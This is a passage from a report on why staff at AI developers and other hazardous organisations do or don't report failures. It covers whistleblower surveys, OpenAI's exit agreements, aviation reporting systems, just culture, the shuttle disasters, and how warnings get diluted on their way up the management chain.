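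These results are encouraging for middle managers, who can make it easier for staff to speak to them. They are less informative about an unaccountable chief executive. The engineer's own manager may be very open but have no power to delay the release, in which case p barely changes.

In the largest survey on fear and futility, more employees cited futility than fear as a factor in deciding whether to report. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed more than 40,000 of them in 2010. In its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 90 percent said it would matter to their decision that somebody would correct the problem, while 62 percent said the same of protection from reprisal. Fifty-four percent said the belief that nobody would do anything might affect their decision to some or a great extent, and 37 percent said this of the worry that they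 might be suspended, demoted or fired.

Their most common worry, at 74 percent, was whether they had enough proof. The engineer has the same worry because she knows the test was wrong but doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

In Edmondson's manufacturing teams, by contrast, the belief that speaking up was futile seemed to matter little. The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Researchers who pooled many earlier studies found that employees' belief that they could have an impact better predicted whether they spoke up, while psychological safety better predicted whether they held something back. These two behaviours were only weakly related, so an employee can regularly report small faults and still withhold one that would embarrass the chief executive.

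We also have good reason to distrust what people say they would do. In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), a stern experimenter told 149 students in Amsterdam about a sensory deprivation study that had left its subjects panicking and some of them hallucinating. He had ignored two who asked him to stop. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part in a repeat of the study, without mentioning the harm. The students wrote the message in the next room, which also had forms for reporting the study anonymously to an ethics committee and a box to post them in.

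Only 9.4 percent of the students reported him, while 14.1 percent refused to write the message but reported nothing, and 76.5 percent did as he asked. When Bocchiaro and colleagues described the situation to 138 other students, 64.5 percent predicted that they would report him and 3.6 percent that they would comply.

The students could leave without penalty and report without giving a name, so the right-hand side of the rule was close to zero. Some may have thought the form pointless, but the researchers gave more weight to the experimenter's authority, which still influenced students after he had left them alone to decide. They also suspected that some of the students who refused did not clearly realise they could do anything more. An organisation can therefore receive very few reports even when nobody is afraid, and staff who are asked whether they would speak up will probably overstate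 their willingness.

### What happened to people who did report

Three economists who studied frauds at large American companies found 27 that an employee had revealed. Ten of those employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town to escape harassment.

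The 82 percent figure is a poor estimate of q for an ordinary report. It comes from 17 people, all of whom exposed a fraud large enough to become public. Employees whose managers quietly fixed a problem do not appear in the data. Five of the 17 also sued for wrongful dismissal, and the economists could not tell whether the company had dismissed them for speaking or they had spoken because of the dismissal.

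Federal employees fared better. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that in both 1992 and 2010, roughly a third of those whose agency had identified them as the source of a report perceived a reprisal or a threat of one. In 2010, 44 percent said nothing had happened to them, and 7 percent said management gave them credit. However, the board surveyed only current government employees, so it missed most of those who had lost their jobs, and it relied on each person's own view of what counted as a reprisal.

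The engineer's q of 0.3 is close to the federal figure only by coincidence, so the match doesn't support the example. The two sets of data suggest that the risk depends heavily on whether anyone learns the reporter's name, and probably on how much damage the report does. The reports that most threaten a leader are also the most likely to matter, so p and q may well rise together.

The economists also found signs that staff respond to incentives. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Health care is one of the few industries where the government buys enough for such rewards to be common. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in industries where the rewards were not available. The difference remained after the economists accounted for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was.

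### Reporting from duty

Many people who report failures would say they did it because it was right, not because they had weighed what they risked and stood to gain. One of the students who reported the Amsterdam experimenter spoke of not wanting the consequences "weighing on my conscience". In another laboratory experiment, 88 of 111 people playing managers took money meant for a donation, and 33 of the employees paired with them reported it, although reporting cost both the employee and the manager money.

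Moral motives may matter more than people expect. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes two surveys by James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz, in which concern for others and loyalty were the factors most clearly linked to whistleblowing. People asked to predict what would matter underrated both factors and greatly overrated features of the organisation. If that is generally true, redesigning hotlines is the wrong way to try to increase reporting.

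To account for duty, we can add a term D to the rule for the value a person places on having reported, whatever comes of it. She then reports if p × V + D > q × L + c. Under the unaccountable leader, the engineer's D would have to exceed 46. If nobody could retaliate, a D of just over 1 would be enough, and if she had her influence back but still faced retaliation, she would need more than 10. Only people with an exceptional conscience will report when they may lose their career by it, though an ordinary conscience is enough when they have little to lose.

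The rule can fit any behaviour if D can take any value, so it does not predict what a particular engineer will do. It helps show which changes would make a difference to which people. Duty can also favour silence, since a fifth of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet partly to avoid harming someone else.

An organisation that relies on its staff's sense of duty to report failures hears mainly from people with unusually strong consciences or unusually little to lose. If it punishes those people for reporting, it soon has fewer of them.

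### What staff at AI developers can lose

Shares make L unusually large at these companies. As Business Insider explained in 2024, start-up employees accept relatively low salaries in exchange for shares that may later be worth millions of dollars. The shares normally vest over several years, so employees come to own them in instalments. An employee who is dismissed loses the unvested shares and ordinarily keeps the rest.

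Staff at a private company such as OpenAI usually can't sell even their vested shares until the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives its staff another way to sell once any initial restrictions end. This gives the employer less control over vested shares, but unvested shares are no safer.

References matter because the labour market is small. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has perhaps half a dozen possible employers, and many of the people who make hiring decisions there know one another. Someone with a reputation for leaking may not find work at any of these companies. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups, while OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired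 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Safety researchers may worry more about losing access to the work than about losing money. Outside the company, they cannot examine unreleased models or see internal test results, so they will not know about the next failure and cannot report it. A conscientious engineer can therefore decide to stay silent and save her credibility for something worse. That is sometimes sensible, but she can use the same reason to stay silent every time.

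### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity, which employees can normally keep, if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported these terms in Vox on 17 May to explain why few former employees had said anything about OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on the long-term risks of AI, had just resigned, and Leike was unusual in writing publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

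Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked people to sign when they left. In the passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, she reported that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

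In the rule's terms, OpenAI had attached a very large L to public criticism. It did not need to carry out the threat. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, which is probably true, but former employees deciding whether to speak could not know that it never would.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting AI progress. He came to think that its safety procedures rarely slowed anything down, and in 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that nothing much changed, according to *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a New York Times article. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

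Kokotajlo's vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was the vast majority of his net worth, and he was prepared to lose all of it. He had already tried reporting to the chief executive and had seen how little it achieved, so a narrow calculation seems to favour signing. But he also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent, and for someone who believes that, V is so large that even a tiny p can justify an enormous loss. He may equally have felt that signing would be wrong whatever the consequences. Few of his colleagues probably shared both his forecast and his willingness to give up the money.

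Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. He said that the company had never taken back vested shares, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that he had not known about the provision but should have. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to accept. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, and Piper reported that these papers gave it almost unlimited power to take shares back. Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had signed such documents. Altman's signature shows that he had access to the terms, though he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many long documents. The case also shows that a leader can fail to know, sincerely or conveniently, about terms that keep other people quiet.

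OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, it also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard exit papers. It would release people already bound by them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

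The reversal took six days, whereas Kokotajlo's private appeal to Altman had changed little in months. Publicity clearly achieved more here than an internal report, but the subject was unusually easy for outsiders to understand. Journalists could quote a contract that put people's savings at risk, and OpenAI still needed to hire people who would read about it. A faulty grading script would be much harder to explain, and the engineer could not expect the same result from going to the press.

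On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current OpenAI employees who signed it withheld their names because they feared retaliation. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to stop using confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to silence criticism, to set up an anonymous process for reporting safety concerns, and to support a culture of open criticism. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

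Acting as a group changed what each of them stood to risk and gain. Thirteen people are harder to dismiss as cranks than one, so p rises, and a company that punishes any one of them attracts attention from the other twelve. Those who had already left also had no job at OpenAI to lose, and the company had just promised not to take away their shares. The letter appeared less than two weeks after that promise, which probably influenced its timing.

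In July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman about the same terms.

### Which terms remain

In 2024, OpenAI changed its standard exit papers so that departing staff can keep their vested shares and still criticise the company. Existing mutual non-disparagement agreements still bind both sides unless they have since agreed otherwise. The change covered only the standard papers, so an individually negotiated settlement could still include a non-disparagement promise.

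Confidentiality obligations also remain, although the "Right to Warn" signatories had objected to them just as strongly. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed Balesni and his two colleagues. A former employee is now free to call the company reckless but can still get into trouble for revealing the test result that shows why. Staff who are dismissed still lose any unvested equity.

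OpenAI promises more protection in writing to people who speak up. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith and provides ways to do so anonymously. It covers serious risks to health or safety as well as breaches of law or company policy, so the engineer could use it even if the faulty test broke no law. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, calls it the most comprehensive such policy at any frontier developer.

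A policy like this lowers q only if staff believe it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. Staff also watch what happens to colleagues. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, knew of no new public case of alleged retaliation at OpenAI between the summer and November of 2025. In January 2026, the same month as the new policy, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

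Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody could prove that their dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this. They want stronger legal protection. Current law covers few warnings about dangers that are not yet illegal. An employee at OpenAI who reads both the policy and the news has to form her own estimate of q, and she may reasonably put it higher than the company would.

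## Judging whether the culture brings failures to light

Staff judge the risk of reporting largely by what happened to the last colleague who brought bad news, and an outsider can judge the culture by the same evidence. Ron Westrum, a sociologist who has studied aviation, hospitals and other hazardous work, sorts organisations into three types by how they handle information. *Generative organizational culture*, DORA's guide for software teams, describes these types. A pathological organisation punishes messengers, a bureaucratic one neglects them, and a generative one trains them, so that staff treat passing on bad news as part of the job and know whom to tell.

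Westrum thinks a leader's priorities create these types, because staff soon learn what earns rewards. If the leader cares most about personal power, people hoard information and use it against one another. If the leader cares about rules and departmental territory, they send it through the usual channels even when those are too slow. If the leader cares about the mission, they pass it to whoever needs it. Nobody can correct an unaccountable leader's priorities, so on Westrum's theory those priorities should shape the organisation more than usual.

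| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messengers | Punishes them | Neglects them | Trains them |
| Responsibility | People avoid it | Stops at the edge of each department | People share it |
| Links between departments | Discourages them | Tolerates them | Encourages them |
| After a failure | Finds a scapegoat | Decides who was at fault under the rules | Asks what in the system went wrong |
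| Usual response to a warning | Suppresses it | Contains it, explains it away or fixes that one case | Fixes every similar case and looks for the cause |

The last row is the easiest to observe. Suppose the engineer tells her manager about the faulty grading script. In a pathological company, he tells her to drop it. In a bureaucratic one, he might file her note where no other team will see it, point out that the model passed its other tests, or rerun this one test and say no more. In a generative company, someone checks every other script built on the same code and then asks why nobody had noticed.

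Westrum's own examples also come from opposite extremes. In 2003 the head of the US Medicare programme threatened to fire his chief actuary if he disclosed budget estimates that troubled the administration. Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts discovered in 1999 that its pathologists had misread 20 of 279 prostate biopsies. It hired consultants to check about 6,000 more, told the state authorities and sent 88,000 letters to patients. Most organisations are harder to classify than these two, and Westrum concedes that systematic tests of his scheme are rare.

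Asking leaders which type of culture they run is not much use. In an article by Paylor (2007), the deputy head of the US Federal Aviation Administration said its air traffic organisation had a very strong safety culture, while a safety official from the controllers' union said it practised "a blame and punishment culture". An expert panel found a similar gap between senior managers and other staff at Boeing in 2024. Records are more informative. In *How to set up a reporting system*, Laursen (2026) lists what the UN's aviation agency expects of a good reporting culture, including that someone investigates every report, that the sender hears back, and that staff can see corrections follow. An assessor can pick ten old reports and check whether these things happened.

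### Better-led wards that recorded more errors

Counting reports can mislead, as the best-known study of the subject shows. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her study of eight units from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

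The investigators recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and the rates were higher in units with better-rated managers. The correlation between a unit's error rate and how well its manager coached staff was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking followed the error rates closely, apart from one unit.

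Edmondson concluded that people in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The way the errors came to light supports her conclusion. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that also showed up in the charts. If the better-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown that too.

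Eight units are very few, though, and only 55 percent of the staff answered the survey. Edmondson also says that her data cannot separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light, so nobody knows which units were safest for patients. The units differed enormously even though staff were reporting in confidence to outside investigators, so an outside recipient does not automatically hear what people are afraid to tell their manager.

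Other hospital research seems to point the opposite way. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, build on earlier findings that nurses' careful safety habits protect patients. In one of those earlier studies, units with better habits reported fewer drug errors over the next six months. But the error counts came from the units' own incident reports, so these units may have made fewer errors, reported fewer of them, or both. A count of failure reports is hard to interpret without a second count that does not depend on staff being willing to report.

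### Injuries missing from the records

Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, and two colleagues had such a second count in the medical insurance claims from a large American construction project. They compared the claims with the official injury logs of 38 companies on the project, and asked workers how seriously their company took safety, which researchers call its safety climate. Companies with a poor safety climate had omitted 81 percent of the injuries that belonged in their logs, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good one. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* also cites these figures.

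Washington State University's *Accident under reporting and safety climate* separates workers who do not tell their employer from employers who do not tell the regulator. The construction study measured mainly the employers, since somebody had already filed a medical claim for each injury, but people often quote its numbers as a measure of how many workers kept quiet. The study is still useful because a regulator who relied on the logs would have missed nearly half the injuries even at the better companies. But a company that falsifies its logs probably neglects safety in other ways, so the poor climate may not have caused the omissions.

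Probst (2015) surveyed 1,238 employees of 33 organisations for *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*. How employees' own supervisors enforced safety was a more consistent predictor of how many accidents they left unreported than the safety climate of the whole organisation. Employees described both their supervisors and their own underreporting, so disgruntled employees could have inflated the connection.

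Findings in the wider literature are inconsistent. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies in which 20 to 91 percent of workers had not reported an injury or illness. Some studies found more reporting where safety practices were better, but in one very large survey of veterans' hospitals, workers who thought management put their safety first reported less. The studies covered problems ranging from needle pricks to back pain, over periods from three months to a whole career, which probably explains much of the variation.

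### Danish air traffic control before and after the law

None of these studies followed an organisation through a change, but Denmark allows a comparison before and after a change in the law. In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting when aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. Parliament passed a law, in force from August 2001, that protected anyone who reported an incident within 72 hours. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the authorities may not prosecute or discipline a person on the basis of the report, and leaking the reporter's identity is an offence. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

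Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of Denmark's confidential reporting system, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). According to the same document, reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The earlier 15 reports therefore all seem to have been of this kind, and most of the 65-fold rise that advocates of confidential reporting understandably like to cite seems to have come from kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported. Pilots already had a reporting system, and their reports rose by just over 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

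The law that granted immunity also made reporting compulsory, with a fine for people who failed to report. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, briefed its controllers, set up a department with six investigators and began telling people what had become of their reports. No comparable group of controllers went without these changes, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The number of reports also depends on which events must be reported. For example, skeyes' *Safety culture* attributes part of the 62 percent rise in Belgian controllers' reports between 2015 and 2016 to a European regulation that had widened the list. A rising count need not mean rising danger. Belgian controllers now file 20 times as many reports as 15 years ago and had no serious incidents last year, according to newmobility.news' *One million flights, zero serious incidents in Belgian skies*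 (2026).

A Dutch case isolates the effect of fear a little better. In 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but imposed no punishment. Even so, controllers' reports then fell by half, according to Moxon, a journalist at FlightGlobal. This is a chilling effect, in which people report less after seeing what happened to somebody else.

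People may be persuaded to report more by the belief that it will make a difference than by the removal of fear. Sidney Dekker and Tom Laursen spent two years with an organisation of 1,400 people where incident reports had gone to line managers, who reprimanded the staff involved. The organisation began sending the reports to a confidential safety team of fellow operators instead. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007) says that reports increased, and that the main reason staff gave in interviews was a feeling that reporting could now "make a difference". Under the old system people had confessed readily, because a quick admission of carelessness ended the questions. One operator said he had let his manager believe a wrong explanation that was kinder to the staff. So a punitive organisation can receive plenty of reports and still learn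 very little from them.

The study is limited because it covers one anonymous organisation, gives no counts and comes from researchers who were close to the new team. But it agrees with the survey of American federal employees, who mentioned futility more often than fear. Under the previous section's rule, the Danish law lowered q, the chance of retaliation, and Naviair's investigators probably raised p, the chance that a report achieves something.

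### Just culture, and who judges the leader

The Danish exceptions follow an idea that safety specialists call just culture. *Just Culture*, from the international air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, uses a definition in which an organisation does not punish people for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Colleagues would rightly think a promise never to blame anyone absurd, because it would also protect a pilot who flies drunk.

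It is hard to decide which actions deserve blame. The Global Aviation Information Network distinguishes honest error, where someone simply did the wrong thing, from negligence, where someone missed a risk they should have seen, and recklessness, where someone saw an obvious risk and took it anyway. The psychologist James Reason proposed a substitution test, which involves asking colleagues with similar training whether they might have done the same in the circumstances. If they probably would have, blame is pointless. Reason thought only about a tenth of the actions that contribute to bad events deserve blame.

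The engineer's colleague would probably pass this test. If the script reads only the first few lines by default, many competent people would have missed the fault. Suppose the chief executive then hears about it and releases the model on schedule anyway, stating that it passed. That looks reckless, because the chief executive knew of the risk. But the job of saying so would fall to the people who classify errors, and at most companies they work in the safety, legal or personnel departments and answer to the chief executive.

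Nothing in the theory exempts leaders, but applying it to them is difficult. Patrick Hudson's expanded version of Reason's scheme sets out what managers and supervisors should answer for at each level. Naviair's investigators can give management a controller's name if they find gross negligence, but they have no equivalent person to report management to. The substitution test is also difficult to use on a chief executive, who has no peers within the company. Directors who are independent enough to want an answer could put the test's question to executives at other companies.

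New Zealand's aviation regulator faced a milder form of the problem. It decided to act only against recklessness, but carelessness was still an offence under the statute, so leniency depended on its director's discretion. The regulator doubted that it could fully convince people in aviation that he would always be lenient, and thought this was why many hesitated to report. An unaccountable leader who promises a just culture also asks staff to rely on one person's discretion, and that person may be the one who made the error. Woodlock, in *Procedural justice for all?*, surveyed aircraft engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal and found that those who thought the process fair were more likely to regard it as legitimate. For the leader's promise to be credible, therefore, someone outside the leader's control needs to classify the leader's own mistakes.

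### The sailor who lost a tool

Some organisations go further and reward people for reporting their own mistakes. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, often tell a story about a sailor who lost a tool on the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier. A jet engine can suck in a loose tool and fail, so he reported it. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched the deck. The next day the commander praised him at a formal ceremony in front of his shipmates.

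The whole crew saw their commander not only praise a junior sailor for reporting a problem he had caused himself, but also divert the aircraft on his word, which was expensive. They learned that a report would bring honour and change what the ship did. This is only an anecdote, and people repeat it because it is unusually neat. Unlike the leaders this report concerns, a carrier's commander answers to an admiral, who would ask hard questions about a wrecked engine.

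Companies more often reward the absence of reports. ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a study in which some construction workers did not report injuries because they feared losing bonuses for a good safety record. Employers presumably introduced these bonuses to make people more careful, but the bonuses also reward people for hiding injuries. At an AI developer, an assessor could ask whether anyone's bonus depends on releasing a model on time, and whether anyone has ever received a bonus for delaying a release.

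### When people no longer see a fault

NASA's two shuttle disasters show that staff do not always recognise a failure and then decide whether to report it, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal these joints, and engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how the engineers came to accept the damage. They investigated it and calculated that the rings had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. Each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation, so worse damage later looked acceptable too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People discussed the damage openly in official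 reviews and classified it as an acceptable risk, so nobody had to hide it.

Fear does not explain those years of acceptance, or even what happened the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that night against launching in the cold forecast for the morning, and their own managers overruled them.

Seventeen years later the same thing had happened with foam insulation. It had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and the agency had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a large piece hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Normalisation helps explain why the managers were not alarmed. Westrum adds that they believed nothing could be done about a damaged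 wing, so they saw little point in looking.

But Harold Gehman found that fear was present at Columbia too. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had not come to see the risk as normal, drafted an email calling the refusal to seek images wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it.

Fear and normalisation need different remedies. Frightened staff need confidentiality, protection from punishment, and to see that colleagues who reported failures have prospered. None of this helps with normalisation, because people do not report what they consider normal. An organisation with this problem should write down before a test what result would count as a failure, put an expiry date on every exception it grants, and bring in people who are not used to its faults. Newcomers will help frightened staff much less, because those staff already know what is wrong. If a leader sets up a hotline to cure normalisation,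 it will receive few reports, and the leader may take that as good news.

It can be hard to tell whether staff keep quiet because they have come to see failures as normal or because they are afraid. In the study that ENR describes, 27 percent of 135 plumbers and pipefitters had at some time left an injury unreported, and 72 percent of those agreed that it had been too small to report, which suggests normalisation. But workers in focus groups for the same research also feared looking weak or not being hired again, according to CPWR, the construction safety centre that sponsored it. Workers who called an injury too small may have believed it or may have been giving a respectable excuse for keeping quiet.

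An assessor can learn more by giving staff a list of specific faults and asking them privately which ones count as failures. If they name faults that nobody has reported, they are probably afraid or think reporting is useless. If outside experts object to things that staff consider ordinary, the problem is normalisation. New employees are good witnesses because they may not yet see these things as ordinary. If the grading script had cut off answers for the last three models without any visible harm, the engineer's colleagues might have told her that this was how the test worked.

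### Whether culture is really the cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote an influential book on industrial accidents, thought that explanations based on culture placed too little blame on powerful people. He saw the Challenger disaster as a case of managers under pressure to launch using their authority to overrule engineers. On this view, power and incentives produce both the culture and the silence, so a workshop on speaking up doesn't address the underlying causes.

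Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to top managers who feel threatened by criticism, especially from subordinates, and who believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and provide few ways to send news upwards. Employees interpret this behaviour together, and the resulting culture rests on a largely accurate view of the people in charge. Morrison and Milliken do not test this theory, but there is some support for its details. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues found that workers at four American health care facilities reported only 63 percent of their serious injuries, partly because they worried about income and careers. The facilities' managers knew that injuries went unreported, yet tended to suspect that workers exploited the compensation system.

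The aviation cases also support the critics. Danish controllers changed their behaviour within a year of a new law, and Dutch controllers changed theirs after one prosecution. The change in penalties surely shifted shared expectations as well.

However, reporting varies a great deal between groups under the same leader. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine, for *Secret Errors Kill*, that she had found "not an 'organizational culture' effect" but one specific to groups of roughly four to 20 people. Nurse managers in one hospital have much the same formal powers and work under much the same rules on pay and discipline, so those rules cannot by themselves explain a tenfold range. How each manager used those powers seems to have mattered a great deal. Probst's finding that supervisors were a more consistent predictor of silence than the wider organisation supports this.

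This is good evidence against the view that the person at the top determines everything. It does not refute Perrow, because a nurse manager is powerful on her own ward, and the nurses who kept quiet were afraid of her. The evidence also comes from ordinary failures. A nurse who reports a wrong dose does not threaten the head of the hospital, so a kind ward manager can protect her. The warnings about the surgeon at Karolinska, by contrast, threatened the whole institution's reputation, and they achieved little.

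An open team may therefore report everyday faults well and still not report anything that would embarrass the chief executive. An assessor at an AI developer should check for each kind of report separately. Comparing teams will show which managers discourage reports of everyday faults, and training or replacing those managers may well help. To check for reports that would embarrass the chief executive, the assessor can ask to see the last one that delayed a release or contradicted the chief executive's public statements, and find out where its author works now. If there is no such report, better middle managers are unlikely to be enough. Somebody with power over the chief executive may have to insist on change, as the US nuclear regulator did when it kept the Millstone plant in Connecticut shut until staff could raise concerns safely.

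## Tracing how warnings are weakened on the way to the top

A warning that one manager welcomes may still have to pass through several others before the chief executive hears it. Suppose there are five managers in the chain, and each passes on 80 percent of warnings intact, which most people would consider conscientious. Only 33 percent (0.8⁵) of warnings would reach the chief executive intact. If each manager passed on 95 percent intact, that figure would rise to 77 percent.

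A separate route, such as a board member staff can telephone, helps a good deal even if it is unreliable. If it works half the time and fails independently of the managers, both fail 34 percent of the time (0.67 × 0.5), so 66 percent of warnings get through.

| Managers in the chain | Chance of arriving through them | Chance with a separate route that works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five, each passing on 80% | 33% | 66% |
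| Five, each passing on 95% | 77% | 89% |
| Two, each passing on 80% | 64% | 82% |
| Four passing on 95% and one passing on 20% | 16% | 58% |

The managers in the last row pass on 80 percent of warnings on average, the same as in the top row, but half as many warnings reach the leaders. One manager with something to hide can cause this drop even when the other four are careful, and an assessor who looked only at averages would miss it.

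The assumption that each person blocks warnings independently may be wrong. An ethics officer who works for the chief executive may block the same embarrassing reports that the managers block. Managers also tend to hold back warnings about the same subjects. Suppose each manager passes on 95 percent of warnings about routine faults and 65 percent of warnings that would embarrass the leader. If the two kinds are equally common, each manager still passes on 80 percent overall. But after five managers, 77 percent of the routine warnings reach the top and only 12 percent of the embarrassing ones do.

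These losses limit p, the chance that a report changes the outcome. If the engineer's warning has a 33 percent chance of reaching the leader, p cannot exceed 0.33, even if the leader acts on every warning received.

Lost warnings also limit what a leader can infer from hearing nothing. Suppose one release in five has a serious fault, somebody always notices it, and nobody raises false alarms. If warnings go through five managers in turn, and each passes on 80 percent of those received, a leader who hears nothing should lower the estimated chance of a fault only from 20 percent to 14 percent. If each manager passes on 95 percent, the estimate should fall to 5 percent.

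Warnings lose force more often than they disappear, and this can happen without anyone quite lying. The engineer tells her manager that the company has no valid result for the pathogen test. He writes that the test may need a rerun. His own manager lists the rerun among several open items, and a director tells the chief executive that testing is complete apart from some follow-up. Economists have proposed several explanations for this behaviour, and these lead to different predictions when nobody can remove the leader.

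### Reporting what the boss already thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained how staff can come to echo a boss who wants the truth. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the process. A boss needs to know some quantity, such as how often a model gives dangerous answers. An employee can investigate, and her estimate becomes more accurate the harder she works. The boss has a rougher estimate. Because nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss cannot pay her for being right and instead pays her for coming close to the boss's estimate.

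This works as long as the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. Her best guess at the boss's figure is then her best guess at the truth, so she investigates carefully and reports what she finds. Once she picks up hints about the boss's opinion, she has an incentive to lean towards it. If her tests suggest 12 percent and she thinks her manager expects 2 percent, she might report 7. If the manager must then please a director who expects 1 percent, the director might hear 4.

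Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Others have disputed how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and honesty. In *On young Turks and yes men*, Häfner and Taylor (2022) found in their model that paying an adviser to do research tempts her to misstate the size of her findings but not their direction. A leader could then still learn whether a risk had gone up or down, but not reliably whether a safety test had met its pass mark, which depends on the size.

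*Why Yes Men* objects that if Prendergast were right, bosses would hide their opinions until the last possible moment, but bosses with yes-men usually make theirs plain. The post suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who judge them by whether their staff agree with them.

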